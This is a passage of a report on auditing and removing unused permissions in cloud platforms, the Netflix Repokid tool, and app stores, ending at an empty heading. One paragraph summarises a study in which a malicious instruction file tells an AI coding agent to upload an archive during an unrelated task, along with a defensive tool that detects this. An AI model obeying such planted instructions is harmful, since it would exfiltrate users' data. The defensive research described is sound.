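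In Google Cloud, the auditor usually has to list the permissions in a named role. The date of the list matters because Google adds and removes permissions. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of role recommendations*, the Editor role has more than 3,000 permissions, while a 2020 sample output in the same guide shows 5,069.

### Google's role recommender

Google Cloud's role recommender automatically compares the permissions an identity holds with those it used in the past 90 days, the longest period it covers. It may then suggest removing the role or replacing it with one that grants fewer permissions. By default, it makes no suggestions until it has 90 days of data. Customers can shorten this to 30 or 60 days for roles on a project, Google's unit for grouping resources, but Google warns that doing so may make the suggestions less accurate.

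The sample output with 5,069 permissions is for a service account, Google's term for a workload identity. The account had used four of those permissions, to create, delete, read and list stored files. Google's tool therefore records at least some data reads, which AWS's action dates leave out.

The recommender also predicts which permissions the account will need but hasn't used. Google trains a model on patterns of use across its customers. If people who use permissions A and B often also use C, the model predicts C for someone who has used only A and B. It also uses data on which permissions Google groups together in its ready-made roles and how similar their names are in meaning. In the example, the model added permission to view the project's details. Google Cloud then looks for the least permissive roles that cover both the used and the predicted permissions. Here, it chose a role with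 full control over stored files.

This should prevent some breakages, but probably not the worst ones. To protect customers' privacy, Google discards patterns that don't occur often enough across its cloud. Restoring a database after a disaster is rare for everyone, so the model may have little data on such tasks, which are also the ones missing from the 90-day record. The model learns from the permissions people used rather than the ones their jobs required, so its predictions can also preserve other customers' habits.

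Access records can overstate how much access was used. For example, a program can ask Google which permissions on a list it holds, and Google counts every permission on the list as used. A security scanner that does this regularly could hide many unused permissions.

The recommender doesn't cover roles granted under a condition, such as an expiry date. It also doesn't cover access from older access control lists or from Kubernetes, a system for running applications that has its own permissions. Suggestions are free for the broadest roles, such as Editor, when granted on a project, folder or organisation. Most other suggestions require a paid security product. Google doesn't apply suggestions automatically.

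Service accounts can also have permission to impersonate other service accounts. An auditor who counts only an account's own permissions will miss everything it could do as another account. Google flags a service account's permission to impersonate accounts in another project, and records whether the service account used that permission in the past 90 days.

### Azure and Entra after Permissions Management

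Azure's activity log keeps 90 days of operations that create, change or delete resources. It doesn't record ordinary reads, so use of a read-only role may not show up there. Reads of stored data appear in separate resource logs, which the customer has to switch on.

Entra, Microsoft's identity service, offers access reviews, in which a reviewer, such as a group's owner, decides whether each member should keep their membership or role. Entra can recommend removing people who haven't signed in recently. This helps find abandoned accounts, but someone who signs in every day to read one report will look active even if they never use their other permissions.

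Microsoft has retired a more detailed tool, Entra Permissions Management. *Important change announcement* (Dadzie, 2025) set the date at 1 October 2025, which Microsoft later moved to 1 November. Directions on Microsoft (2025) notes that the company stopped selling the tool without a direct replacement, and takes this as a sign that few customers had adopted it. Guides that still recommend the tool are out of date.

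The remaining checks are in Defender for Cloud, Microsoft's cloud security product, which covers Azure, AWS and Google Cloud. Microsoft changed them less than a year after Goldstein (2025) assured customers, in *The Future of CIEM in Microsoft Defender for Cloud*, that all the existing functions would stay. (CIEM, or cloud infrastructure entitlement management, is the industry's name for such tools.) According to Microsoft's *What's new in Defender for Cloud features* (2026), since February 2026 the product has identified inactive identities by their unused role assignments instead of their sign-ins. The inactivity window grew from 45 days to 90, and identities less than 90 days old are exempt.

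The new method gives better evidence of disuse, and for Azure it takes read permissions into account. But in AWS it no longer checks whether the identities of virtual machines and similar services are inactive. A company's count of inactive identities could therefore fall in February 2026 even if the company hadn't removed any.

| Source | How far back | Detail | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
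| AWS last-accessed data | At least 400 days for services; since 2020, 2021 or 2023 for actions | Services and management actions | Actions on data, `iam:PassRole` |
| AWS unused-access findings | 1 to 365 days, or 90 in Security Hub | Services and tracked actions | The same, and access newer than the window |
| AWS policy generator | Up to 90 days | Services and some actions, without resource names | Actions on data, `iam:PassRole` |
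| Google role recommender | Up to 90 days | Individual permissions | Conditional roles, access control lists |
| Azure activity log | 90 days | Operations on named resources | Reads |
| Defender for Cloud | 90 days | Identities and role assignments | New identities; inactive machine identities in AWS |

### The published figures

The best-known figures on unused cloud permissions come from companies that sell tools to remove them. Microsoft's *2021 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* (2021) drew on risk assessments at more than 150 organisations and found that over 90% of identities used less than 5% of their permissions. It ends with an advertisement for CloudKnox, the product that became Entra Permissions Management.

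A graphic in the same report misstates this share of identities as "95% of permissions are unused".

Based on more than 500 assessments, Microsoft reported in 2023 that identities used only 1% of the permissions granted to them, and concluded that the gap had grown. The two reports don't support that conclusion, because the 2021 figure counts identities, the 2023 figure counts permissions, and the organisations changed.

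Microsoft didn't explain how it calculated the 1%, and some of its other 2023 figures are hard to reconcile. It found ten workload identities for every human one, which makes people about 9% of all identities. It also found that more than half of all identities were "super admins", with access to everything. Even if every human were a super admin, workloads would have to make up at least 82% of super admins. Microsoft gives their share as "over 40%", which is compatible with 82% but an odd way to report it. The figures probably come from different sets of identities, or from averages across organisations.

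Inactive identities also lower the percentage. Microsoft found that over 60% of identities had used none of their permissions in 90 days. If these held as many permissions on average as active identities, an overall average of 1% would mean that the active ones used about 2.5%. An administrator would delete an inactive identity but give an active one a narrower role, so a single percentage covering both is of little help.

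Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026) separates active workers from inactive ones. Oso, which sells access-control software, analysed 3.6 billion permissions held by 2.4 million workers and found that they used 4% in 90 days. Workers who used at least one permission used 17% of theirs. If both figures cover the same permissions, active workers held only about 24% of the total, and most of the unused permissions belonged to workers who used none.

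These are people's permissions in business applications, such as customer databases, so the 4% can't confirm Microsoft's 1% for cloud platforms. Oso also counts a permission as fully used if a worker opens one document out of 1,000, so it separately measured how much of the sensitive data they could access workers opened, which was 9%. Oso concludes that workers have ten times the access they need, but this assumes they don't need any record they didn't open. A support agent may need access to all customers' records because nobody knows who will call.

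Oso acknowledges that its data come from companies that already invest in access-management tools, and Microsoft's data come from organisations that had a risk assessment. Either group could be more careful than average or have worse problems, so the direction of the bias is unclear.

An independent check would need records from many customers, and the providers are best placed to publish one. The figures in Google's example imply that 0.08% of permissions were used, but the example illustrates a feature and isn't a survey. The nearest academic measurement is probably the IFTTT study by Fernandes and colleagues. It tested what the service could ever need, not what it had used in 90 days, so it would likely find less excess.

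Most granted cloud permissions probably go unused, since one broad role can contain thousands and no program needs them all. The exact percentages are much less reliable, so 1% and 4% are poor benchmarks for a company.

### How one administrator changes the average

Suppose a company has nine programs that each have 20 permissions and use 10 of them. It also has one administrator role with 10,000 permissions, of which 30 are used. The company uses 1.2% of its permissions overall, but 50% if the administrator role is excluded.

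| Situation | Granted | Used | Share used |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10,180 | 120 | 1.2% |
| All excess removed from the nine programs | 10,090 | 120 | 1.2% |
| Only the administrator role cut, to 60 permissions | 240 | 120 | 50% |

Removing every unused permission from nine of the ten identities makes no visible difference to the average. The administrator's excess is worth reducing, perhaps by granting the role only for limited periods, but the 1.2% doesn't show that nearly all the excess belongs to one identity. Averaging the ten identities' own percentages gives 45%, which hides the size of the administrator's excess.

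A better measure would weigh what each unused permission could do and how many resources it reaches. Microsoft's Permissions Creep Index was one such measure. It combined an identity's unused high-risk permissions with the number of resources the identity could access, but Microsoft dropped it from Defender for Cloud in the February 2026 change. Its weights may have been too coarse anyway, because Microsoft classed more than half of all permissions on the main cloud platforms as high-risk. Google's ranking is even coarser, with public access to data first, the broadest roles second, and everything else at the lowest priority, including a narrow role that can delete a company's only backups.

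A company can do better by listing the few actions it most fears, such as someone deleting the customer database, reading the payroll or granting themselves more access. For each one, the auditor counts the identities that could do it and those that did it during the window. Suppose the administrator and three of the nine programs can delete the customer database, and only the administrator has ever done so. Taking that permission from the three programs removes only 3 of 10,180 permissions, too few to show up in an average, but it cuts the number of identities an attacker could use to delete the database from four to one.

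Policies show how many identities could take an action, so that count doesn't require logs. Counting the identities that did take it is harder when the action is reading payroll files, because in AWS that requires logging data events. A company that can't afford to log every read can start with payroll and its other most sensitive data.

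## Deciding which unused permissions to remove

An auditor who finds an unused permission still has to decide whether to remove it, because the program may need it for a job that hasn't come up yet. The same five steps work for phone apps, browser extensions and cloud accounts:

1. Check that the record would have shown the permission in use. If the log doesn't cover that kind of operation, treat the permission as unknown, not unused.
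2. Estimate how likely the observation window or the tests were to miss a real use.
3. Ask the program's owner about rare jobs, such as closing the year's accounts or recovering from a disaster.
4. Compare the expected cost of removing the permission with the expected harm of keeping it.
5. Remove it in stages, with a quick way to restore it.

### How often a window misses a needed permission

Suppose a program uses a permission at random moments, r times a year on average, and the auditor has records for T years. Divide the window into n slices so short that none is likely to contain two uses. Each slice has a chance of about rT/n of containing one, so the chance that all the slices are empty is (1 − rT/n)^n. As the slices get shorter, this approaches

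```
chance of seeing no use = exp(−rT)
```

where exp(−rT) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power −rT. A 90-day window is 0.247 years. If the program uses the permission four times a year, rT is 0.99 and the chance of missing it is 37%.

| Average use, at random times | Missed by 90 days | Missed by 365 days | Missed by 400 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 times a year | 5% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
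| 4 times a year | 37% | 2% | 1% |
| Once a year | 78% | 37% | 33% |
| Once in five years | 95% | 82% | 80% |

Many jobs run on a fixed schedule rather than at random. If a job runs on one fixed date each year, a 90-day window misses it about three times in four, much as it would a random yearly use, but a 400-day window always catches it. A 90-day window nearly always catches a job that runs every 91 days, although it would miss 37% of permissions with four random uses a year. If all four uses fall in the same week, however, the window is about as likely to miss them as it is to miss a single yearly use. An auditor may therefore learn more from the owner's job schedule than from a few extra months of logs.

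A short window with no recorded use also rules out only frequent use. A permission used at random 12 times a year has a 5% chance of going unseen for 90 days, so an auditor who wants 95% confidence can conclude only that the program uses the permission less than about once a month.

The 78% in the table is the chance that the window misses a needed permission, which is different from the chance that an unseen permission is needed. Suppose a company has 1,000 permissions, of which 900 are useless and 100 are each needed for a different task that comes up at random, once a year on average. During a 90-day window, the company will use none of the 900 and only 22 of the 100, which leaves 978 unseen. It will need about 49 of those in the following year, or 5%.

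### What a clean set of test runs shows

For tests, the matching formula uses p, the chance that any one run uses the permission:

```
chance of seeing no use in n runs = (1 − p)^n
```

If 2% of runs use a permission, 50 runs will miss it 36% of the time and 150 runs 5% of the time.

Medical researchers face the same problem when no patient in a trial has a given side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the "rule of three" for samples of more than 30. If none of n patients has the side effect, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is 3/n. The rule comes from setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p. After 300 test runs without a use, an auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of runs need the permission. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* favours a formula that works for any confidence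 level. At 99% confidence, the limit for 300 runs rises to about 1.5%.

A limit of 1% may still be too high, since a program that runs 1,000 times a day could fail ten times a day. The tests also have to resemble real use. If an auditor tests the delivery drivers' app 300 times but never files an accident report, the auditor can't tell from those tests whether the app needs the microphone.

A more direct test is to remove a permission and see whether the task still succeeds. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this for the instruction files that AI coding agents read. The paper's tool lists the permissions a file requests, has the agent perform a task with all of them, then repeats the task from the same starting point with one removed. If both results pass the same functional tests, the task didn't need that permission.

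In one example, a developer asks an agent to rename a function, and a malicious instruction file tells it to upload an archive first. A log would show that the agent used its permission to upload, but the renaming succeeds without the upload. The tool flagged all 314 malicious files in the evaluation and wrongly flagged 3 of 85 harmless ones, at an average cost of $0.22 per file.

The result applies only to the task tested. Removing a permission may not reduce access if another permission covers the same folder, so Shi and colleagues check that it does. Two permissions can also substitute for each other, so that the program still works if either one is removed but fails if both are. An auditor should therefore finish by running the program with all the permissions on the removal list removed together.

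### How well past use predicts future need

Policy mining generates a whole policy from access logs. A policy that allowed only the exact requests in the log would soon fail, for example when someone created a new file. *Mining Attribute-Based Access Control Policies from Logs* (Xu and Stoller, 2014) therefore lets policies include some access that the logs don't show.

Sanders and Yue (2019), in *Mining Least Privilege Attribute Based Access Control Policies*, treat a policy as a prediction. They learn rules from an observation period and score them on the period that follows, using two measures:

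```
true positive rate  = access allowed and used / all access used
false positive rate = access allowed but unused / all access unused
```

A perfect policy has a true positive rate of 1 and a false positive rate of 0. A lower true positive rate shows under-permission, because the policy refused something a person tried to do. A higher false positive rate shows over-permission.

Sanders and Yue analysed 4.7 million AWS log entries from 38 people at a software company over 16 months. They left out programs because programs behaved so consistently that it was easy to derive a good policy from the logs. People were much harder to predict. The average user performed 66 different actions in the first month and 168 over the full period, although the two averages cover different groups of users.

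Among windows of 7 to 60 days, the 30-day window had the highest combined score, 0.9993 out of a perfect 1. The score fell slightly to 0.9987 at 60 days, probably because a longer window captures old habits as well as real needs. A simpler method, from Sanders and Yue's *Minimizing Privilege Assignment Errors in Cloud Services*, grants the permissions people used in the window. It scored 0.9269, against 0.9973 for the newer method, which did better by generalising. For example, one of the newer method's rules lets three users perform any action in a service for setting up infrastructure, provided they logged in with a second factor.

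These scores make the policies look better than they are. The false positive rate is calculated by dividing by the number of possible combinations of user, action and circumstances, which was 510 million in most of the experiments, so a rate of 1% would still allow about 5 million combinations that nobody used.

*Automatically Reducing Privilege for Access Control Policies* (D'Antoni, Ding and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that narrows an existing AWS policy instead of writing a new one. The tool matches each logged request to the statement that allowed it, then replaces the statement's wildcards with the narrowest readable pattern that covers those requests. In the paper's example, teaching assistants can perform any action that starts with `s3:Get` on any file for a class. The log shows only `s3:GetObject` requests in the `fall` folder, so the tool limits the assistants to that action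 and folder, though they can still open homework that students haven't submitted yet.

The tool removed an average of 76% of the permitted actions from 11 roles in colleagues' AWS accounts. To see what the narrower policies would break, D'Antoni et al. built each one from the first part of a three-month log and tested it on the whole log. When they used the first 10% of requests, one role's policy would have allowed only 62% of the requests in the whole log. When they used the first half, all 11 policies allowed every request.

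That result is good, but most yearly jobs wouldn't run in a three-month period. Eleven roles are also too few to rule out a substantial failure rate. Even if they were a random sample, zero failures would be compatible with up to 24% of similar roles failing, by the test-run formula.

*Permissions on the Loose* (2026) points out that policies learned from logs also miss whatever the logs miss, including code that nothing has triggered. *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (2026) cites earlier work for the view that no mining algorithm produces a completely accurate policy, so a person has to revise the result.

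### Comparing the cost of removal with the harm of keeping

A permission is worth removing if

```
q × B  <  a × H
```

Here q is the chance that the program will need the permission in the coming year, and B is the loss if it is missing, including the time to restore it. Similarly, a is the chance that someone will abuse the permission in that year, and H is the harm that abuse would cause.

H should include only the harm a permission adds to what an attacker could already do with the others. If an attacker can already delete every book in a shop's database one at a time, removing permission to delete the whole table prevents little harm. Harm also depends on how permissions combine. Parkinson and colleagues would forbid an AI agent to combine untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to send data out or change things. Removing any one of the three is enough, so the auditor can choose the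 one the agent needs least.

Parkinson and colleagues also suggest weighting an operation's power as 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering (changing settings or other people's access). These weights are a starting point, not measurements, and the researchers deliberately left out confidentiality. Oso likewise advises companies to restrict modifying, deleting and exporting before reading. An auditor should still move permission to read payroll or medical records up the list.

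Suppose an auditor sorts 200 unused permissions by how much power they give and how quickly they can be restored. A permission is "quick" if someone can restore it before much goes wrong, at a cost of $200. It is "slow" if about $10,000 of damage happens first, as when a backup fails unnoticed. As in the earlier example, the chance of needing each permission within a year is 5%. The chance of abuse is 1%, and the harm is $10,000 for permissions to read, $30,000 for permissions to write and $90,000 for permissions to administer.

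| Power | Restoration | Permissions | Expected cost of removing each | Expected harm of keeping each | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administer | Quick | 20 | $10 | $900 | Remove first |
| Write | Quick | 50 | $10 | $300 | Remove |
| Read | Quick | 100 | $10 | $100 | Remove |
| Administer | Slow | 8 | $500 | $900 | Remove, with emergency access |
| Write | Slow | 12 | $500 | $300 | Keep for now and ask the owner |
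| Read | Slow | 10 | $500 | $100 | Keep |

The auditor removes 178 permissions, and the company will need about nine of them within a year. These mistakes will cost about $5,700. The eight powerful permissions that are slow to restore account for $4,000 of that.

The dollar amounts are invented, and the chance of abuse is the hardest number to estimate. But the decision to remove permissions that can be restored quickly doesn't depend much on that estimate. Removing the 100 read permissions is worthwhile if the chance of abuse is above 0.1% a year. The decision is less clear-cut for the 12 write permissions, which the auditor should remove if the owner's answer lowers the chance that they'll be needed from 5% to below 3%.

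The rule leaves out the work of removing permissions. If an engineer spent $100 of time on each read permission, removing one would cost $110 in total, more than the $100 benefit. The company should therefore automate the easy removals and save people's time for the 30 permissions that are slow to restore.

### Removing permissions in stages

The auditor can first replay logged requests against the new policy and list any it would refuse. This catches badly written policies. An early version of D'Antoni and colleagues' tool tried to cover all of a role's unused actions with one pattern, and produced a rule that denied every request. A replay can't reveal a job that isn't in the log, so the auditor should then send the owner the list of permissions and a removal date, with time to object.

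Token Security (2026), a vendor, recommends removing permissions first in a canary, a small part of the system that receives changes before the rest. Someone then has to watch for refused requests. Bengtson and McPeak, in *Reducing Risk of Credential Compromise @Netflix*, explain that most refusals are noise when the aim is to detect stolen credentials, because they can also come from a developer trying out a new service or a program that has lost a permission it seldom uses. An auditor needs to find the second kind, and can do so by comparing each refusal with the list of permissions removed from the identity that made the request. Some programs fail without an error, so the auditor should also check that backups and reports still appear.

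Restoring a permission has to be quick, or people will find a way around the removal. Bengtson describes an engineer who needs a file at two in the morning and borrows another application's permissions for the night. Restoring only the missing permission is usually better than restoring the whole previous policy, which would bring back all the other excess permissions and could undo later changes.

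### Netflix's Repokid

Netflix automated this process for its AWS roles with Repokid, which it released as open-source software. In *Interview with Travis McPeak* (Farrow, 2018), one of Repokid's developers describes how it works. Each new application gets a role with a standard set of mostly harmless permissions. After a set time, Repokid removes the ones that AWS's records show the application hasn't used. Developers who want a permission back have a quick conversation with the security team. An abandoned application eventually loses all its permissions, which is useful because nobody is fixing its security flaws.

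The documentation for Netflix's *Repokid* describes several safeguards. By default, the program ignores roles less than 90 days old and waits seven days between scheduling a removal and making it eligible to run. Administrators can exclude roles that perform occasional actions, and they can restore previous versions of each policy. If Netflix considers a permission especially dangerous, Repokid can remove it from every role that holds it, even through a wildcard.

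For a role that has just turned 90 days old, the window would miss 78% of permissions with one random use a year. Repokid therefore depends on its exclusion list and on quick restoration. Bengtson and McPeak say Netflix also warned developers, let them opt out, and removed a permission only if it was easy to restore.

McPeak told Farrow that the method eventually produces "perfect least-privilege policies" because the application uses everything that remains. That claim is too strong, since an application can use permissions it doesn't need. Repokid also relied on AWS records that covered whole services, according to Policy Sentry's *Comparison to other tools*, so an application that only read stored files could keep the right to delete them. In a 2018 conference abstract, McPeak said removal took no manual effort from developers or the security team, but the exclusions and restorations did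 take some.

Netflix's published accounts are a good guide to procedure but not to error rates. Bengtson and McPeak concede that they inconvenienced some developers, but neither their talk nor the interview gives the number of permissions removed, applications broken or permissions restored. *Reducing AWS Permission Explosion* (Moolrajani, 2023) gives a count for one AWS role, which fell from 763 permissions to 618 after losing those for a type of resource it didn't use, but one role can't show how often removal causes trouble. A company can measure this itself by removing a batch of easily restored permissions and counting how many of them people ask to have back.

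Repokid's code may need work before anyone uses it. In May 2025, Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source projects, listed its last update as July 2023.

### Emergency access

Some permissions are for events that may not happen for years, such as rebuilding a database after an attack. Even a 400-day window would miss 80% of permissions used once in five years, so lack of use is almost no evidence that they are unneeded. But these permissions are often powerful, so it is dangerous to leave them with a program that runs every day.

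The usual solution is to keep recovery permissions out of everyday programs and give them to a separate emergency identity, often called a break-glass account. The company stores the account's credentials securely, sends an alert whenever anyone uses it, and excludes it from automatic removal. The account also has to work when the company's normal login system is down, since that outage may be part of the emergency.

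A company should practise using its disaster-recovery account, for example by restoring a backup to a test system twice a year. A drill shows whether the account has enough permissions, and the auditor can check the log to see which ones it used. The auditor should be cautious about removing the rest, because a different disaster might require them.

### Misuse and improper use in the record

If an attacker took over a program before the observation window began, the permissions they exploit will count as used, and a policy based on that window will preserve them. D'Antoni and colleagues assume that their logs contain no malicious requests, partly because companies often run applications in a trial mode before launch. This assumption is reasonable for a new application, but less so for a role that has been in use for years.

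*An Automatic Attribute Based Access Control Policy Extraction from Access Logs* (2020) criticises some earlier mining methods because they can't handle logs that contain wrongly granted access. A method that tolerates noise may ignore a few stray requests, but if an attacker copies the payroll every night, it will probably treat the copying as legitimate. An attacker who knows about a 90-day rule could also keep a permission by using it once every 89 days.

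*Pincer* (2026) is a system that decides which resources an AI agent may access, partly based on what the agent accessed for earlier tasks. It treats this history as untrusted because an attacker could exploit it to influence later decisions.

An auditor should exclude known incidents from the usage window. When a permission is used for the first time after a long period of disuse, the auditor should investigate before treating that use as evidence that the permission is needed. Bengtson and McPeak describe an application whose behavior was very regular until it suddenly listed the company's storage folders, a common first step for an attacker. McPeak contacted the developer, who was experimenting. In another case, a researcher who had broken in ran an attack tool that made a call Netflix never used, and the security team stopped the intrusion.

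However long an auditor watches for unused permissions, they will miss one that a legitimate program uses for something unrelated to its job, such as the contacts permission in the delivery drivers' app. The auditor can block access to contacts on a test phone and check whether drivers can still find addresses and photograph parcels. If they can, the developer should have to explain what the app uses contacts for.

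## Requiring developers to justify sensitive permissions

When a permission looks excessive, an app store can advise the developer that the request is unusual, demand a written reason, or refuse to publish the app. Google Play does all three, while Apple relies on written reasons backed by refusal. Refusal has reduced access far more than advice has, but it also blocks some useful apps. A written reason is of little use unless someone can check it.

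### Warning developers whose apps differ from their peers

Since August 2017, Google has warned developers when their app requests a permission that hardly any similar app requests. *Reducing Permission Requests in Mobile Apps* (Peddinti, Bilogrevic et al., 2019) explains how Google finds the similar apps. The researchers trained a model that turns each app into a list of 200 numbers, based on its name, category and description and on which other apps people click while viewing it. Apps with similar lists count as similar. On the model's distance scale, Gmail is 0.41 from another email app and 0.85 from a chess app. Google compares each app with the 150 to 200 apps nearest to it. Store categories alone are too broad for this comparison, since "Travel and Local" includes both navigation and hotel booking apps.

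The warning appears in a report for developers who submit an app for testing before release. It names the permission, shows how few similar apps use it, and adds that unnecessary permissions can affect the app's visibility in the store. Developers can ignore it. At first, Google sent a warning only if fewer than 1% of an app's peers requested the permission. It raised the threshold to 3% in September 2018.

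By February 2019, Google had warned 19,215 apps about 28,446 permissions. Developers of 11,289 apps (59%) removed at least one permission, but they removed only 5,725 (20%) of the permissions Google had warned them about. Even if each of those 5,725 came from a different app, only 30% of the warned apps dropped a permission that Google had flagged. The other apps in the 59% dropped only permissions that Google hadn't flagged. Peddinti and colleagues think the warning prompted developers to review their whole list of permissions. This is possible, but many apps drop permissions without any warning.

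The study has two comparison groups that show how many:

| Group | Apps | Removed at least one permission | Average number removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual permission, warned | 19,215 | 59% | 2.7 |
| Unusual permission, not warned | about 12,000 | 45% | 1.7 |
| No unusual permission | over 1 million | 9% | 0.3 |

The second group is the fairer comparison. If the warned apps would otherwise have behaved like that group, the warning led 14% of them, or about 2,700 apps, to remove at least one permission, and another 45% would have done so anyway. On the same assumption, the warning led to about one extra removal per warned app, or roughly 19,000 of the 51,591 permissions that warned apps removed.

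The second group's developers received no warning because they didn't get the testing report, so Google did not choose at random which developers to warn. Developers who test their apps before release may also update them more often, and each update is a chance to remove a permission. Some of the 14 points could therefore come from differences between the developers rather than from the warning.

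Google's *Helping Developers with Permission Requests* (2020) reports that nearly 60% of warned apps removed permissions, which affected over 55 billion installs. It omits the 45% figure. The 55 billion also includes removals that would have happened anyway, and is based on the assumption that every user updated to the latest version.

Developers removed the camera permission after 7% of warnings, but they removed GET_ACCOUNTS, which gives access to the list of accounts on the phone, after 65%. An app that requests the camera probably has a feature that uses it, even if its competitors don't. The study didn't check whether the apps needed the permissions they kept or removed.

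Peer comparison can't detect an unnecessary permission if enough similar apps also request it. If every wallpaper app requested the user's location, none of them would get a warning. In their discussion of limits, Peddinti and colleagues mention only groups in which more than 97% of apps request an unnecessary permission, but under their own rule a much smaller share is enough to prevent a warning. If 6 of an app's 200 peers (3%) request the permission, Google sends no warning. Longo and colleagues' comparison of Microsoft 365 apps had the same weakness.

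### Google's limits on text messages and call logs

In October 2018, Google announced that most apps would lose access to text messages and call logs. Bankhead (2019), in *Reminder SMS/Call Log Policy Changes*, explains that developers had 90 days to remove the permissions or submit a form saying why they needed them. In January 2019, Google prepared to remove apps whose developers had done neither. Developers who had submitted the form had until 9 March to get approval or drop the permissions.

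Bankhead lists what reviewers considered:

- whether an average user would understand why this type of app needs full access
- how much the feature benefits users
- how important the permission is to the app's main purpose
- the risk if all apps with the same use had this access
- whether a narrower alternative exists

The fourth criterion lets Google refuse an honest app because other apps with the same purpose might abuse the data. The fifth often let developers keep a feature without the permission. For example, an app that texts a code to verify a user's phone number can use the SMS Retriever, an Android function that gives the app that one message without access to the rest of the inbox.

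In *How we fought bad apps and malicious developers in 2019*, Ahn (2020) reports a 98% decrease in apps accessing this data and says the remaining 2% need it for their core function. Ahn gives no counts and doesn't explain how Google measured the drop. The figure doesn't distinguish apps that switched to a narrower alternative from those that lost a feature or left the store. Still, the drop is so large that the policy must have caused most of it. In the peer comparison, where developers could ignore Google, they kept 80% of the permissions Google questioned.

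Google made the rule easier to enforce by tying access mainly to whether an app is the phone's default for texts, calls or voice assistance, which Android can check. According to Google's *Permissions used only in default handlers*, an app must ask to become the default before it requests the permissions. Reviewers then don't have to judge whether an app needs text messages, because the user has chosen it to handle them.

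Other apps need a temporary exception. Google has allowed exceptions for uses such as backup, caller identification and device automation, if the app has no other way to provide its core function. It refuses call recorders, family locators and predictive keyboards, among others.

### Declaration forms and the rules in 2026

Google's *Declare permissions for your app* describes the form that developers fill in for these and other sensitive permissions. The developer selects the app's core function from a list, provides a video showing it, and supplies a test login if the function requires one. Review can take several weeks, during which the new version stays unpublished. A developer with an urgent fix can remove the sensitive permissions and publish within hours.

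The delay itself discourages excess requests, because an unneeded permission that once cost a developer almost nothing can now hold up a release.

Google is extending this approach to more permissions. Its policy page gives these dates, except for photos and videos, where the rule already applies:

| Access | Who may keep it | Date |
|---|---|---|
| All photos and videos | Apps whose core function needs more than a photo picker | 28 May 2025 |
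| All contacts | Apps whose core function needs more than the contact picker | 27 January 2027 |
| Precise location | Apps that need more than a one-time location button or an approximate location | 27 January 2027 |
| Call log, to verify an account by phone call | No app | 27 January 2027 |
| Devices on the local network | Apps whose core function needs more than a device picker | 25 August 2027 |

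Google will end the call-log exception because developers now have other ways to verify accounts. The rules for contacts, precise location and the local network apply to apps built for Android 17 or later, so a developer could keep broad access for a while by building for an older version, as some developers did when Android 6 let users refuse permissions.

Google (2026) announced the contacts rule in April. Google's *Understanding restricted permissions with minimum scope alternatives* sets out the declaration's two main questions. Developers must identify the features that use contacts and explain why the picker, which shares only the contacts a user selects, isn't enough. The listed uses include call screening, backup and AI assistants that carry out commands such as "Call them at". Google says that apps typically shouldn't request full access just to share files or invite a friend, and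 that having built their own contact picker doesn't justify full access.

The second question is more useful because it is about the difference between broad and narrow access. A developer who answered only the first could truthfully write that an app uses contacts to invite friends, and a reviewer might then approve access to the whole address book.

The developer of the delivery drivers' app would have trouble answering either question. Only the app's marketing library uses contacts, and that use is neither a feature for drivers nor on the list. The developer would have to choose "Other", explain the library to a reviewer, or lie.

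Google's yearly totals don't show how well its reviews work. Google says it prevented 1.3 million apps from getting excessive or unnecessary access to sensitive data in 2024 and over 255,000 in 2025, about 80% fewer. It doesn't explain the drop. Developers may have requested less, since Google now warns them about permissions while they write their code, but Google may also have checked less strictly or counted differently.

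### Reasons written for Apple and for users

Apple requires developers to write a purpose string, a short message in the permission prompt that tells the user how the app will use the data. In a video for developers, Apple says insufficient purpose strings are a common cause of rejection. Apple also looks for access that makes no sense for the app. It says an app with no health or fitness features may fail review if its code even refers to HealthKit, the interface to the user's health data.

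Apple also requires developers to give reasons for using some functions that need no permission from the user. Apps can misuse these functions for fingerprinting, which combines details such as a phone's model and screen resolution to recognise it across apps. Apple's *List of APIs that require declared reasons now available* explains that developers must select one or more approved reasons for each function and may use it only for those reasons. Developers record their selections in a file called a privacy manifest. Apple began notifying developers of missing reasons in autumn 2023, and MacRumors' *Apple Developers Required to Justify Use of Some APIs* (2023) reported that Apple would reject apps without a valid reason from spring 2024.

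The approved reasons are precise. For example, reason 3D61.1, quoted in Mysk's *Does Apple’s Required Reason API Thwart Device Fingerprinting?* (2024), lets an app include the time when the phone last started in an optional bug report. The app must display this time prominently in the report and may send it off the phone only if the user chooses to submit the report. Developers must also declare reasons for any third-party libraries they include. Mysk considers this a burden, but one that teaches developers why to limit such access.

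Google has similar requirements for extensions and OAuth applications. The Chrome Web Store requires developers to justify each permission an extension requests. An OAuth application that wants one of Google's restricted scopes, such as full access to a Gmail mailbox, must pass a review, and may need an outside security assessment if its servers handle the data. Broad requests are still common among extensions despite the written justifications. A third of the extensions in Tyler and De Oliveira Nunes's 2024 survey declared access to every site. Some of them need that access, but the developer of any extension can easily write that it works on every site.

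### Whether stated reasons are true

The available audits suggest that apps often give users no reason for a permission request, or a wrong one. *A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement* (Cao, Xia and colleagues, 2021) cites two. Tan and colleagues analysed about 4,000 iPhone apps and found an explanation in only 19% of permission requests. Liu and colleagues examined about 83,000 Android apps and found that fewer than a quarter explained their requests, and that a significant proportion of the explanations stated an incorrect purpose. Both audits predate Apple's required reasons and Google's current forms, so they don't show how accurate today's declarations are.

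Reviewers can catch some false reasons easily. In a forum post titled *Violation of Permissions policy*, the developer of a QR-code scanner shared a rejection notice from Google Play. The developer had declared the scanner to be the phone's default app for texts, calls and voice assistance, and Google replied that it was none of these. The developer may have ticked the boxes that seemed most likely to win approval. The claim was easy to check because it came from a fixed list and concerned functions that would be visible in the app.

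A reason that is true but incomplete is harder to detect. Suppose the delivery app's developer added a button for calling a colleague from the driver's contacts. A video would show the button working, but it wouldn't show the marketing library reading the same contacts. To find that, a reviewer would have to trace which code reads the contacts and where the data goes. Google and Apple forbid undeclared uses, and Google threatens to suspend apps or close developers' accounts for them, but these rules deter only developers who think they might get caught.

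### How explanations affect what users refuse

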